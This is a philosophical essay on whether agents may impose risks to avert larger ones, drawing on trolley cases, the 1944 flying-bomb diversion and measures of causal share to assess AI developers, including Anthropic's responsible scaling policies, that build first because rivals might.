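In Philippa Foot's original case, the brakes of a trolley fail. The driver can stay on the main track, where the trolley will kill five workmen, or steer onto a side track, where it will kill one. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, reports that everyone she asked would let the driver turn, and nobody would let a surgeon cut up a healthy man to save five patients with his organs. Foot's explanation was that the driver will kill someone whatever he does, so he should kill fewer people, whereas a surgeon who refuses to operate only lets his patients die.

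Thomson answered with a case in which the driver has fainted and a passer-by is standing next to a switch. If the passer-by does nothing, she kills nobody. Foot's explanation therefore implies that she must leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought she was permitted to throw it.

Thomson also did not think it enough to say that the surgeon uses his victim and the passer-by doesn't. In one variant of the trolley case, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley would hit them if the body of a heavy man on the loop didn't stop it. The passer-by now needs the man to be there, just as the surgeon needs his patient, but Thomson could not believe that an extra piece of track makes a major moral difference.

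Thomson's own answer is that the passer-by may turn the trolley if two conditions hold. The passer-by must make the thing that threatens five people threaten one person instead, and must do so by means that don't themselves infringe that person's rights. Pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path meets the first condition but not the second, since pushing someone infringes his rights even if he comes to no harm. When both conditions hold, Thomson's "distributive exemption" lets people arrange for a harm that will happen anyway to fall on fewer victims. *Trolley Cases and Being "in the Realm"* (Barnwell 2010) quotes a simpler test from one of Thomson's earlier papers, based on whether the agent does something to the threat or to a person.

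Two of Thomson's examples resemble the plant case. In the first, which comes from Foot, a hospital could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. Thomson thinks the hospital must not make the gas. In the second, fumes from the heating system of the building next door are heading for a room with five people in it, and Thomson thinks someone may deflect them towards a room with one. The first example is like venting and the second is like closing the damper, except that the one person faces certain death instead of a 1 in 100 chance of it. If someone may divert certain death, it is hard to see why she may not divert a small risk of death, so a constraint against imposing risk should have the same exemption.

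However, Thomson's second condition is harder to apply to risk. She says that turning the trolley would do the one workman no wrong if it somehow missed him. Someone who thinks Russian roulette wrongs a sleeper even when the chamber is empty can't easily agree, because turning a trolley towards a man exposes him to a grave risk whether or not it hits him. The best reply is that the condition concerns what the agent does to someone, such as pushing him, besides exposing him to the diverted threat. Thomson also suspects that the passer-by infringes the workman's right to life, though permissibly, and she could say the same about a right against risk.

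Thomson admitted that it wasn't clear to her why there should be an exemption only for diverting harm. One attempt to explain this is Kamm's idea that turning the trolley substitutes one person for five without subordinating him to them.

### Thomson's retraction

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson decided that the passer-by must leave the switch alone after all. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, sets out Thomson's argument and disputes it. Thomson adds a third option, a track on which the passer-by himself is standing. She argues that if he wants to save the five and could do so by sacrificing himself, he may not sacrifice the workman instead. But morality doesn't require him to give up his life, so he may let the five die. Even when he can't sacrifice himself, he can't decently impose on the workman, who hasn't agreed to it, a sacrifice he would refuse to make. Thomson still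 allows the driver to turn the trolley, because he would otherwise kill five people.

Kamm replies that imposing a loss on someone is different from demanding that he volunteer for it. A government may sometimes draft people who would not volunteer and have no duty to. Someone may shield the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off the shield towards another person, even if she wouldn't shield them when it would bounce towards her. Kamm also thinks Thomson gives the driver too much freedom. If he may kill one person because he would otherwise kill five, he may also press a button that topples a man from a bridge into the trolley's path, which Kamm thinks is impermissible. Shaver adds in *Character and the Trolley* that most people approve of turning the trolley although they know all along that the workman hasn't consented.

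These replies seem strong enough to keep the exemption. If Thomson's later view were right, a developer could not appeal to diversion, since by stopping it would only be letting its rivals cause a catastrophe. If its staff were willing to face the same danger, that would answer her objection to imposing a harm on others that one would refuse to bear oneself, but the public would still not have agreed to the danger.

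A developer that helped to start the race might claim to be more like the driver. A case in Thomson's earlier article counts against this. A surgeon has poisoned five patients to inherit their money, and now repents. If he doesn't save them, he will have murdered them, but he still may not cut up a healthy man for the organs that would save them. Similarly, having helped to start a race gives a developer more reason to stop it, but no special permission to endanger people in new ways.

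### Diverting the flying bombs

In 1944, the British government had to decide whether to divert a real risk. Germany began firing flying bombs at London that June. The bombs were poorly guided, and German engineers relied on spies in the city to tell them where the bombs were landing. Many of these spies had become British double agents. Burri reconstructs from Cabinet papers what the British did with this chance to redirect the bombs.

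The British assumed that the bombs were aimed at Charing Cross, in the centre of London, but the average point of impact was about four miles short, in Dulwich, to the south-east. Sir Samuel Findlater Stewart, who chaired the committee that organised home defence, proposed that the double agents report real explosions selectively, so that the Germans would think they were overshooting and shorten their range. The bombs would then fall further to the south-east, in less built-up districts. An official report estimated that moving the average point of impact six miles in that direction would prevent 1,600 deaths a month, while a shift to Charing Cross would cause 500 more.

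Ministers rejected the plan in July and told the officials to confuse the enemy instead. Herbert Morrison, one of the ministers, reportedly asked who they were "to act as God". Findlater Stewart answered that confusion was impracticable, because the Germans would calculate an average from whatever the agents reported. In August, with Churchill present, ministers allowed the officials to encourage the Germans, within limits, to believe that they didn't need to lengthen their range. Over the whole campaign, the flying bombs' average point of impact was in Beckenham, eight miles south-east of Charing Cross. Burri thinks this suggests that the officials went ahead with the original plan.

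The plan meets Thomson's conditions well. The Germans were going to keep firing, the deception changed where their bombs landed, and the British added no explosives of their own. The plan also diverted risk in the strict sense, because nobody could say which residents would die as a result. It shows that someone can divert a threat that depends on other people's choices, since the German crews could have stopped at any time.

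Burri points out that philosophers usually misdescribe the case as a choice between leaving the bombs to fall on central London and actively sending them elsewhere. The double agents had to report something unless they fell silent, so every option ministers seriously considered involved acting. She thinks the best objection to the plan was that it singled out one group to suffer the worst of the attack. The anti-aircraft guns and barrage balloons in the countryside also brought some bombs down on people who would otherwise have been safer, but those people remained much safer than Londoners.

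She concludes that the plan could still have been justifiable on one condition. Anyone who diverts a threat must then try as hard to stop it as they would have had to if it were still heading for the larger group. If the government had relaxed once the bombs were falling on fewer people, it would have been risking those people's lives partly to save itself trouble. The condition is just as reasonable for AI developers. If a company justifies building a system by saying that its rival's would be worse, it can't then treat the smaller danger as a reason to do less about safety.

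### What building first would have to do

Thomson's cases suggest that an agent diverts a threat only if the threat is already in motion, she acts on that threat, and she does not create a new source of danger.

A trolley keeps rolling without anyone's help, but a rival's AI project needs money, computers and many further decisions by its staff. The flying bombs show that a threat can be diverted even when it depends on such further contributions. The test is whether the harm will occur unless the agent intervenes. A rival that has finished a dangerous system and plans to release it next week resembles the German crews, but one that has only announced an ambition, or that would give up if its competitors did, does not. Two companies might each be building dangerous AI only because the other is, in which case each would be helping to sustain the threat it treats as inevitable.

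The second requirement is also difficult to meet. Building a system does not directly affect a rival's system. It may persuade the rival's managers that they have lost the race, take away their customers and investors, or give the developer the power to block them. The British deception also worked by changing what people believed, but it changed the path of bombs that were already threatening London. Building first is more like the British firing smaller rockets at London themselves because the Germans would then cease fire.

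That plan would create a new source of danger, and so does building a new system, whatever the rival does. A developer could instead buy the rival's project and finish the same system more carefully. It would then take control of an existing danger, as the passer-by takes control of the trolley, but people don't usually mean this by building first.

| What the rival's project does | Was a threat already in motion? | Does building first act on that threat? | Does it create a new source of danger? |
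|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Yes, if it would otherwise have gone on | Yes, indirectly | Yes |
| Slows | Yes, if it would otherwise have gone on at full speed | Only in part | Yes |
| Continues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Speeds up | Only in part, since some of the danger is a response to the developer | Yes, but it makes the threat worse | Yes |

The exemption can distinguish Thomson's two hospital cases only if we identify a threat by its source. A defender could try to avoid the last column by describing the threat more broadly, as dangerous AI in general, which is coming whoever builds it and which the developer only diverts. But an equally broad description would permit the hospital to make the lethal gas, which Thomson forbids, because death was coming for five patients and the hospital diverted it towards one.

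So building first replaces one danger with another rather than diverting it, even when the rival stops. It is like sending a light trolley down a track to block a heavy one that is rolling towards a group of people, when the light trolley might kill them itself. Thomson's exemption doesn't cover this, because the light trolley is a new threat. However, the exemption is there to justify moving harm from some people to others, and if everyone on the track becomes safer, there may be no such transfer to justify. The developer's best argument is therefore the one that lets the operator replace a rival's 5 per cent risk to the bystander with a 1 per cent risk. That argument depends on the potential victims being the same and on the heavy trolley actually stopping.

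People who argue about AI companies sometimes overlook that building dangerous AI first may not stop a rival from building it too. In one online discussion, someone imagined an employee who puts the chance of doom at 15 per cent if her company is the first to build artificial general intelligence, a system roughly as capable as people at most tasks, and at 30 per cent if another company is. Someone else replied that she had to consider whether the others would build it anyway. If a rival does, and the two dangers are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − (0.85 × 0.7), or about 40 per cent. The first participant agreed that the benefit wasn't simply the difference between the two figures, but suggested that whoever builds first may influence how people use the technology and what rules governments adopt. That would count as slowing the threat or making it safer, but a developer needs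 evidence that rivals and governments will respond that way.

The developer's excuse is weakest if its entry speeds up the rival. A new competitor can draw money into the field and show others what works. The developer would then add a danger of its own and increase the one it said it was averting.

### Bob and the surgeon

In an online exchange, two people debated whether Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, should stop building more capable systems. The critic argued that nobody may race towards something that could well cause human extinction, even if joining the race would make extinction slightly less likely. The other participant agreed that Anthropic was speeding up AI development and didn't defend its actual conduct, but thought a plan broadly like Anthropic's might be permissible. This participant pointed out that if you decide not to kill someone, he lives, whereas if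 you decide not to build AI, someone else may build it and everyone may die anyway.

The critic answered that the same can be true of murder. If you discover that several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not try to murder him yourself using a method slightly less likely to succeed.

This is surely right about Bob, but much of the example's persuasiveness comes from the word "murder". Someone who tries to murder Bob is aiming at his death, which is wrong at any probability on Nagel's explanation. The example also leaves out what the other killers will do. If they will try again whenever an attempt fails, one more attempt only makes Bob's position worse. Suppose instead that they will certainly kill Bob unless a friend of his scares them away for good by firing a shot close to him, with a 1 in 20 chance of hitting him. She isn't aiming to hurt him, and he would probably thank her.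 So the analogy shows that other people's plans don't justify an attempted killing, but it leaves open whether they can ever justify imposing a risk.

The defender replied with a different comparison, arguing that a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness because it lowers the patient's overall chance of dying, even though it introduces new risks. The critic objected that operating without the patient's consent would be wrong even if it improved his chances.

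The surgeon case shows that creating a new danger can be permissible when it protects the person it endangers. But most people think a surgeon may operate without consent only if the patient is unconscious or otherwise can't answer, and a patient who can answer has the right to refuse. The public can answer, at least roughly, through elections and laws, and some of its members have already said no. The critic suggested that a company's position might become merely "morally murky" if it announced loudly that it was building a potential doomsday machine and asked the government to shut down the whole industry, itself included. A third participant compared this to asking for consent. The defender liked the idea but doubted that what governments do always reflects what people would want if they were well informed. That doubt is reasonable, but it applies equally to a company's claim to know what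 the public would want.

The surgeon also has better evidence about the larger threat than the developer does. An illness takes its course whatever the surgeon decides, and doctors have seen many patients with the same disease. A rival company may respond to what the developer does, and nobody has seen how such a race ends. The critic made this objection too, comparing people who treat advanced AI as inevitable to a general who says war is inevitable and so never takes responsibility for starting one. Governments could still agree to ban the largest training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models.

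| Analogy | Does the person at risk consent? | Does the agent aim to kill? | Are the victims the same? | Is the larger threat certain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murdering Bob less reliably | No | Yes | Yes | Nearly, as the critic describes it |
| Scaring off Bob's killers with a risky shot | Not asked, but he would probably agree | No | Yes | Yes, by stipulation |
| Operating on a dying patient | Normally yes | No | Yes | Nearly |
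| Building AI before a rival | No | No | Mostly | No |

A developer that builds dangerous AI first is closer in intention to the surgeon than to Bob's murderer, but it has less consent and less certainty than either the surgeon or Bob's friend. That doesn't make the developer a murderer, but the surgeon's justification depends on the consent and certainty that the developer lacks. Even if the developer were permitted to build, others would not have to let it. Kamm would let the person on the side track send the trolley back, and a public in danger may likewise stop a developer by law.

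### Nuclear weapons

The defender also asked whether the critic's rule would oblige countries to give up their nuclear weapons unilaterally. Possessing them carries some risk of nuclear winter, a collapse of the climate after a large nuclear war, since a false alarm, for instance, could lead someone to launch. The defender wanted countries to promise not to use nuclear weapons first and to disarm together, but not to disarm alone while their enemies stayed armed. The critic replied that if nuclear winter were a serious threat to human existence, disarming alone might well be the ethical choice, and that a country in that position should at least campaign openly for everyone to disarm.

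Nuclear deterrence resembles building first in that the people at risk haven't consented and the benefit depends on what an adversary would otherwise do. But a country that keeps nuclear weapons protects its own citizens largely by endangering those of another country, so it has a weaker claim than a developer to be protecting the people it puts at risk. Unlike a developer, it also threatens to kill a great many civilians if deterrence fails.

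The comparison supports the developer less than it seems to, because nuclear weapons deter only as long as nobody fires them. Another participant in these debates remarked that once two enemies both have them, neither wants to use them, whereas AI companies have a commercial reason to keep going further than their competitors. A country can keep a deterrent for decades without launching anything, but a developer that wants to stay ahead has to keep building more capable systems, each of which may add to the danger.

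## How should one developer's share of the risk be measured?

A developer that builds dangerous AI because a rival is building it usually claims that the world is safer with its system than without it. Someone exposed to the risk may care more about what the developer's own system could do to her. The two could agree on every probability and still disagree about how much risk the developer imposes, because one is measuring the change in overall risk and the other the risk from that system.

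Suppose two companies, D and R, might each build a dangerous AI system. The chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent if only R builds, 10 per cent if only D builds, and zero if neither does. If both build, it is 18 per cent, with 6 percentage points coming from D's system and 12 from R's. R's system is less dangerous when D also builds, perhaps because R copies D's safety methods to keep its customers.

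D's counterfactual difference is the total risk if D builds minus the total risk if it doesn't, which is 18 − 20, or −2 points. Its causal share is the part of the total risk that would come about through its own system, which is 6 points. So by one measure D makes the world safer, and by the other it imposes a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. The two differ because D's presence also removes 8 points of risk from R:

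counterfactual difference = causal share + change in the risk that comes through others = 6 + (12 − 20) = −2

A third measure, from game theory, is the Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's output among its members. To find D's Shapley value, we imagine the companies entering one at a time and average what D adds over both possible orders. If D enters first, the risk goes from 0 to 10, so D adds 10 points. If D enters second, the risk goes from 20 to 18, so D adds −2 points. The average is (10 − 2) / 2, or 4 points.

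| | Counterfactual difference | Causal share | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 18 − 20 = −2 | 6 | (10 − 2) / 2 = 4 |
| R | 18 − 10 = 8 | 12 | (20 + 8) / 2 = 14 |
| Sum | 6 | 18 | 18 |

The causal shares and the Shapley values each add up to the whole risk of 18 points, but the counterfactual differences add up to only 6. Someone who wanted to divide the cost of insuring against a catastrophe would therefore need the causal shares or the Shapley values. That doesn't mean D should use either measure to decide whether to build.

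### Why count only the difference?

In a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) on "mistakes in moral mathematics", Derek Parfit argued against crediting each person with a share of what a group achieves. In his example, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and it takes four people to raise the lift that will save them. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself, in which case a fifth person will take your place. If you credit yourself with a quarter of the hundred, you will stay, because 25 is more than ten, and the ten will die. You would make the same mistake using the Shapley value, which divides the hundred equally among the five possible rescuers and so still credits you with 20.

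D's choice looks similar. D can't bring about a world without R, yet its Shapley value is calculated partly by imagining one. If D avoids its 4 points, or its 6, by refusing to build, everyone's risk rises from 18 to 20 per cent.

This is a good argument against using shares to decide which outcome is best. But it makes no difference to the miners who saves them, and no constraint forbids you to leave the platform. Ana's refusal to kill one person also leaves more people dead, so if the bad result of refusing were enough to discredit causal shares, it would also discredit the constraint against killing.

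### "If I don't, someone else will"

The counterfactual difference works poorly for overdetermined harms, where each of several acts would have been enough to cause the harm. In another of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each gunman's counterfactual difference is zero, yet they have plainly murdered him. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if that act by itself makes nobody worse off.

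Something similar can happen with risk. Suppose D and R would each create a 20 per cent risk by building alone, but when both build, competing for a reputation for safety lowers the total to 18 per cent. Each company's counterfactual difference is then −2 percentage points. Each can truthfully say that it makes the world safer, given what the other is doing, although together they have raised the risk from zero to 18 per cent.

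Companies guided by the counterfactual difference don't have to end up in this position. If R stopped, D's counterfactual difference would become +20, so a company guided by it would stop too. Two companies that cared only about the total risk could agree not to build, and neither would have a reason to break the agreement as long as it could see the other keeping it. A company that appeals to the difference it makes should therefore be willing to stop if its rivals do.

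Jonathan Glover discussed two excuses of this kind in a 1975 essay. A scientist who takes a job developing weapons might say that his contribution is too small to matter, or that someone else will do the work if he refuses. Glover thought the first excuse was bad. If a hundred bandits each steal one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls, the villagers lose their lunch just as if each bandit had taken a whole bowl. The second excuse is harder to answer, because it may be true. Glover contrasted it with Solzhenitsyn's remark that official lies may come into the world and even dominate it, "but not through me". Anyone who thinks the causal share matters most has roughly this attitude. Glover, who leaned towards judging acts by their consequences, doubted that people should hold to it whatever the results.

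### Which measure does a constraint need?

A constraint concerns what an agent does herself. This seems to favour the causal share, because the counterfactual difference also counts what D stops R from doing. Suppose the only rule were that nobody may increase the total harm. If Ana kills one person to stop five killings, her counterfactual difference is 1 − 5 = −4 deaths, so the rule would let her kill. It would also let her do nothing, which an instruction to minimise killings would not. But the rule would never forbid a violation that prevents a larger number of equally serious violations, so it would be agent-neutral in effect.

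The multiplicative model gives the same result. K is again the extra weight an agent gives to harm she does herself, so D compares K × 6 with the 8 points it removes from R. When K is 1, this comparison gives the counterfactual difference. When K is more than 8/6, or about 1.33, D may not build.

However, a strict limit on causal shares is hard to accept in same-victim cases, where it could forbid the operator to make the bystander safer. It helps to calculate the counterfactual difference separately for each person. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, D's entry lowers each person's risk from 20 to 18 per cent. But suppose that R's system threatens only the northern half of a country and D's only the southern half, and that the halves have equal populations. Without D, northerners face a 20 per cent risk and southerners face none. With D, northerners face 12 per cent and southerners face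 6. The sum still falls from 20 to 18, but D has endangered the south to protect the north. A rule against raising the total would permit this, while a rule against raising anyone's risk would forbid it. So a constraint becomes agent-neutral in effect when it lets one person's gain cancel another's loss, not merely when it compares the risk with what would otherwise have happened.

The causal share still matters, because D might change nobody's risk at all. The dictator's arms trader is in this position if a competitor would sell the same weapons, and so is each of Parfit's gunmen. D can answer the complaint that it has left people worse off by saying that someone else would have done the same. But that gives D no positive reason to be the one who endangers them, whereas making all of them safer would. It seems best to treat the causal share as the risk D has to justify, and the difference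 D makes to each person as one possible justification. D would then have to show that it makes people safer, not merely that it makes no difference.

The causal share can also be too small. Suppose D's entry makes R hurry, which raises the risk through R's system from 20 to 24 per cent, and D's own system adds another 6 points. The total is now 30 per cent. D's causal share is still 6 points, but its counterfactual difference is +10. D should count the extra 4 points along with its own 6 because it provoked them, even though they come through another company's product. It should subtract any reductions in risk only for the people who benefit from them.

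### Imagining the field without Anthropic

In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about AI risk, used both kinds of measure to explain why he was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. He tentatively thought that Anthropic was good for the world on balance, and said he felt worse about the state of AI when he imagined it without Anthropic. This is a judgement about its counterfactual difference. He weighed the ways Anthropic might intensify the race against the useful things a leading company can do, such as safety research on the newest models and support for the right regulations. He added that imagining the world without Anthropic also requires imagining what its staff would otherwise be doing.

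But Carlsmith also thought that Anthropic had a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important role in it, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. Here he was concerned with what Anthropic itself might bring about. The two views are consistent, because he was describing what the world should allow, not saying that Anthropic should shut down alone. He thought the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was that someone else might build it instead, and he supported restraints that would stop everyone.

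Carlsmith considered the objection that each company should follow the policy it would want all of them to follow. He replied that some competitors seem determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does. This is a fair reply, since an agreement between D and R is stable only if both care enough about the total risk. But a company should still find out which of its rivals would stop.

Another Anthropic employee, Holden Karnofsky, took a mixed view in an interview, speaking only for himself. He said he would not want to be part of building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If its intentions were unclear, he would consider what difference pausing would make, such as whether other companies would stop too or just laugh.

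In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, makes the same comparison as Carlsmith. He argues that the company could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. He hopes that rivals will copy its good practices to attract staff and customers, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing, Anthropic induces others to race, and that its safety standards are too low to make up for this. They disagree about whether Anthropic's existence raises or lowers the overall risk, and neither could settle this by examining Anthropic's models alone.

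A company also has alternatives to building other than not existing. Suppose D could reduce R's risk from 20 to 15 per cent by publishing safety research and lobbying for regulation, without building a dangerous system. The total risk would then be 15 per cent, rather than the 18 per cent it would be if D built a system. Building lowers the risk by 2 points compared with a world without D, but raises it by 3 points compared with a world in which D only does research and lobbying.

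A defender could say that nobody would listen to D if it had no leading product. Amodei thinks that a leading company has more influence over the others, but that a company that isn't leading still has some. A company deciding whether to build its next system should compare building it with the other things it could do now. The good its existence has already done doesn't count in favour of the next system.

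### Pausing only with a lead

For several years, Anthropic's safety policy came closer to limiting the risk from its own models, whatever other companies did. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic gave up this approach in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), saying that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards.

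*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone at Anthropic who takes significant responsibility for the policy change, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It also concedes that people could easily have believed the promise to pause was unconditional, and that Anthropic was to blame. In criticisms included in thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the activist Nathan Calvin complained, among other things, that the new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

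An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the current wording of the commitments about competitors. The main one applies if Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Under another commitment, if every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

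In both situations, a careless Anthropic would probably increase the total risk. If D has no rival, its counterfactual difference equals its causal share, 10 points in the invented example. If its rivals are careful, D adds a danger that they don't. But Anthropic makes no commitment to delay when it has a close and careless rival, which is when the two measures are most likely to differ. A limit on causal share would still apply to D then, even if a limit on its total counterfactual difference might not.

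Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. In April 2026 it clarified that it was always free to do so, which is different from having a duty to. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models that November.

Other companies have made similar exceptions. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could relax its safeguards if it confirmed that a rival had released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It also had to judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition limits OpenAI's causal share of the risk, but only loosely if the rival is very careless. In the February 2025 version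 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that some precautions do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a limit on causal share. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if the systemic risks stemming from it are acceptable, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

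### Whose estimates count?

D's figure of −2 depends on R alone creating a 20 per cent risk, which nobody can check by observation once D has built its system. If the true figure were 17 per cent, D's counterfactual difference would be +1. D can run tests on its own system, so it has better evidence about its causal share than about what R would have done without D.

D also has a financial interest in the answer. Carlsmith acknowledged that employees who own shares in an AI company lose money if it puts safety ahead of profit, and that this could bias their judgement. He planned to accept his shares for now and keep thinking about it.

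In an online discussion of moral limits on supporting AI companies, one writer argued that such a limit applies only to people who believe the company is likely to cause great harm. Otherwise, the writer thought, we would be judging people by our beliefs instead of theirs. This is partly right, since someone with good reason to think a company harmless isn't knowingly endangering anybody. But it would excuse a carelessly optimistic developer. As in Steigleder's pistol case, we should judge D by what a reasonable person would conclude from the evidence D has or could easily get.

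Even reasonable estimates can lead to too much building when several companies make them separately. Suppose that building would raise the total risk, but each of five companies has an independent 20 per cent chance of concluding that building would lower it. The chance that at least one reaches that conclusion and builds is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. A company whose estimate is more favourable than those of others with similar evidence should suspect that it has made a mistake.

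Anthropic's policy includes some protection against biased estimates. It uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for an argument that the risks of Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. If Anthropic judges that the risk across the industry is high and relies partly on such an argument, it must also explain how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. But the policy requires outside review only in certain cases, such as when the Trust asks for it or when a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information.

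Anyone who says "unavoidably" here assumes an answer to the hardest question, whether the rivals' risks would still be there if Anthropic behaved differently. Anthropic and its rivals can't inspect one another's laboratories to find out. A regulator with access to all of them could much better estimate what each would do if another stopped. Without such an independent estimate, the public has little reason to accept D's figure of −2, and D should treat the 6 points of risk that come through its own system as not yet justified.

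## May an agent impose a risk now in order to impose less later?

A developer can also justify a risk by appealing to its own future conduct. It may say that it has to hurry now to gain a lead, so that it can slow down when AI becomes most dangerous and endanger people less over the years. The larger risk it hopes to avoid is then one it would impose itself. In a similar variant of Ana's choice, she will kill five people on Friday unless she kills one other person today.

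Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, points out that the usual agent-relative defence of constraints doesn't help Ana decide which killings to avoid. On that defence, she should attend to her own killings, but all six would be hers.

### Four rules that look like one

Sylvia has promised to do something for César today and something for Asha and for Beth next week. She then discovers that she must break either her promise to César or her promises to Asha and Beth. Hammerton uses this case to show that a constraint against breaking promises could be any of four rules.

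| Rule | What it implies for Sylvia |
|---|---|
| Do not break promises | She acts wrongly whatever she does |
| Do not break promises when you are able to keep them | No verdict, if she would have to be able to keep all three |
| Minimise your own promise-breaking | She must break her promise to César |
| At each moment, minimise your promise-breaking at that moment | She must keep her promise to César |

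All four rules forbid Sylvia to break a promise to enable two strangers to keep theirs, so the ordinary paradox of deontology doesn't distinguish between the rules. Hammerton thinks the first two rules are implausible because Sylvia gets no guidance from them.

The last rule is moment-relative, since it gives priority to what the agent does now. On its own, it gives too little weight to her future violations. If Sylvia could ensure that she keeps next week's promises by doing an easy task today, the rule wouldn't require her to do it. Hammerton fixes this by adding the third rule as a subordinate one, so that she must also prevent her future violations whenever she can do so without committing one now.

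A defender of a moment-relative rule must also specify when a violation happens. In another of Hammerton's cases, an anarchist called Carlo is throwing a grenade into a crowd when he realizes that this is wrong. It is too late to stop, but he can flick his wrist to the left and kill one person, or to the right and kill two. Suppose that if the grenade goes to the right, it will jam and kill the two a few minutes later. If a killing happens when the victim dies, the moment-relative rule requires Carlo to send the grenade towards the two. That is hard to believe, so a defender of the rule would do better to date a violation by the agent's act. Carlo is then choosing between killing one person now and killing two people now. Dating violations by the act also works for constraints against imposing risk, because someone who releases a slow-acting chemical endangers people at the time of release,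 even if nobody falls ill for years.

### Johnson's answer and its critics

Johnson calls it "mere agent-relativity" to hold that agents may violate a constraint to minimise their own violations. She rejects this view in favour of a constraint relative to both agent and time, so Ana must not kill today, even to stop herself from killing five people on Friday. She thinks a constraint of this kind solves both versions of the paradox and fits people's original motives for believing in constraints.

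In a passage that Bruns quotes, Johnson contrasts the agent-relative view with an impartial perspective from which our own acts are on a par with other people's. Someone who counts today's killing as one of her lifetime total also takes an impartial perspective, though only on her own life. If Ana may refuse to view everyone's killings impartially, perhaps she may also refuse to view her own that way.

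The main objection is that a time-relative rule makes an agent work against herself. Cote (2021), in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, argues that widely accepted requirements of consistency in choice give us a duty to commit fewer rights violations now when this is necessary to avoid committing more later, provided that the later ones are at least as serious. Suppose that on Monday Ana will have to choose between killing one person that day and killing five on Friday. Nothing she does on Sunday will kill anyone that day, so under Hammerton's repaired rule she must arrange to kill the one, for instance by asking a friend to hold her to it. On Monday, the same rule forbids her to kill the one, so she has to ask the friend to release her.

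Johnson could reply that planning to kill someone is already wrong, so Ana should never have made the arrangement. This may be right about killing, but it is less convincing about risk, because people who run industrial plants have to plan which risks to impose and when.

Another worry is that it seems strange for the date of an act to matter morally. Explanations based on the victim don't need it to. On Bruns's account, the constraint limits what an agent may do, but the reason for the limit has nothing to do with her in particular and need not depend on the time either. The person Ana could kill today has the same standing whether Ana or a stranger would kill the five. Steuwer likewise claims that his account, which concerns the agent's relation to her would-be victims, explains why we may not commit one violation to minimise our own violations overall. According to Hammerton, deontologists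 who appeal to the agent's integrity often accept this kind of minimising, while those who appeal to the victim's dignity often reject it.

The victim-based answer seems the best of these, but it isn't complete. Steuwer's argument about the bomber relied on her having already planted the bomb, so that she could now only fail to save the five. Ana hasn't yet done anything to the people she will kill on Friday. They can complain that she is going to *kill* them, which is as serious as the complaint of the person she could kill today. But they are entitled to demand only that she not kill them on Friday, and she can usually do that without killing anyone today.

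### One operator on two dates

Suppose that last week the plant operator started a chemical reaction that nobody can stop. On Friday the tank will burst and kill five people unless she vents it on Monday, which would kill a bystander. This case has the same structure as the bomber's. If the only rule is to minimise her own killings, she must vent the tank, but on Steuwer's view she must not.

Now suppose there is no reaction. The operator intends to run five batches on Friday, each of which would kill someone, and venting on Monday would use up the ingredients. Even if her only duty is to minimise her own killings, she must not vent, because she could leave the gas in the tank and cancel the batches, and then nobody would die.

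She might object that she knows herself and will run the batches anyway. Actualists think that what a person ought to do now depends on what she would in fact do later, while possibilists think it depends on what she could do. If the operator also had a duty to minimise her own violations, actualism would let her cite her future killings as a reason to kill the bystander, who could hardly accept that as a justification. If she doubts her self-control, she should give the keys to someone else or warn the plant's manager, since neither harms anybody.

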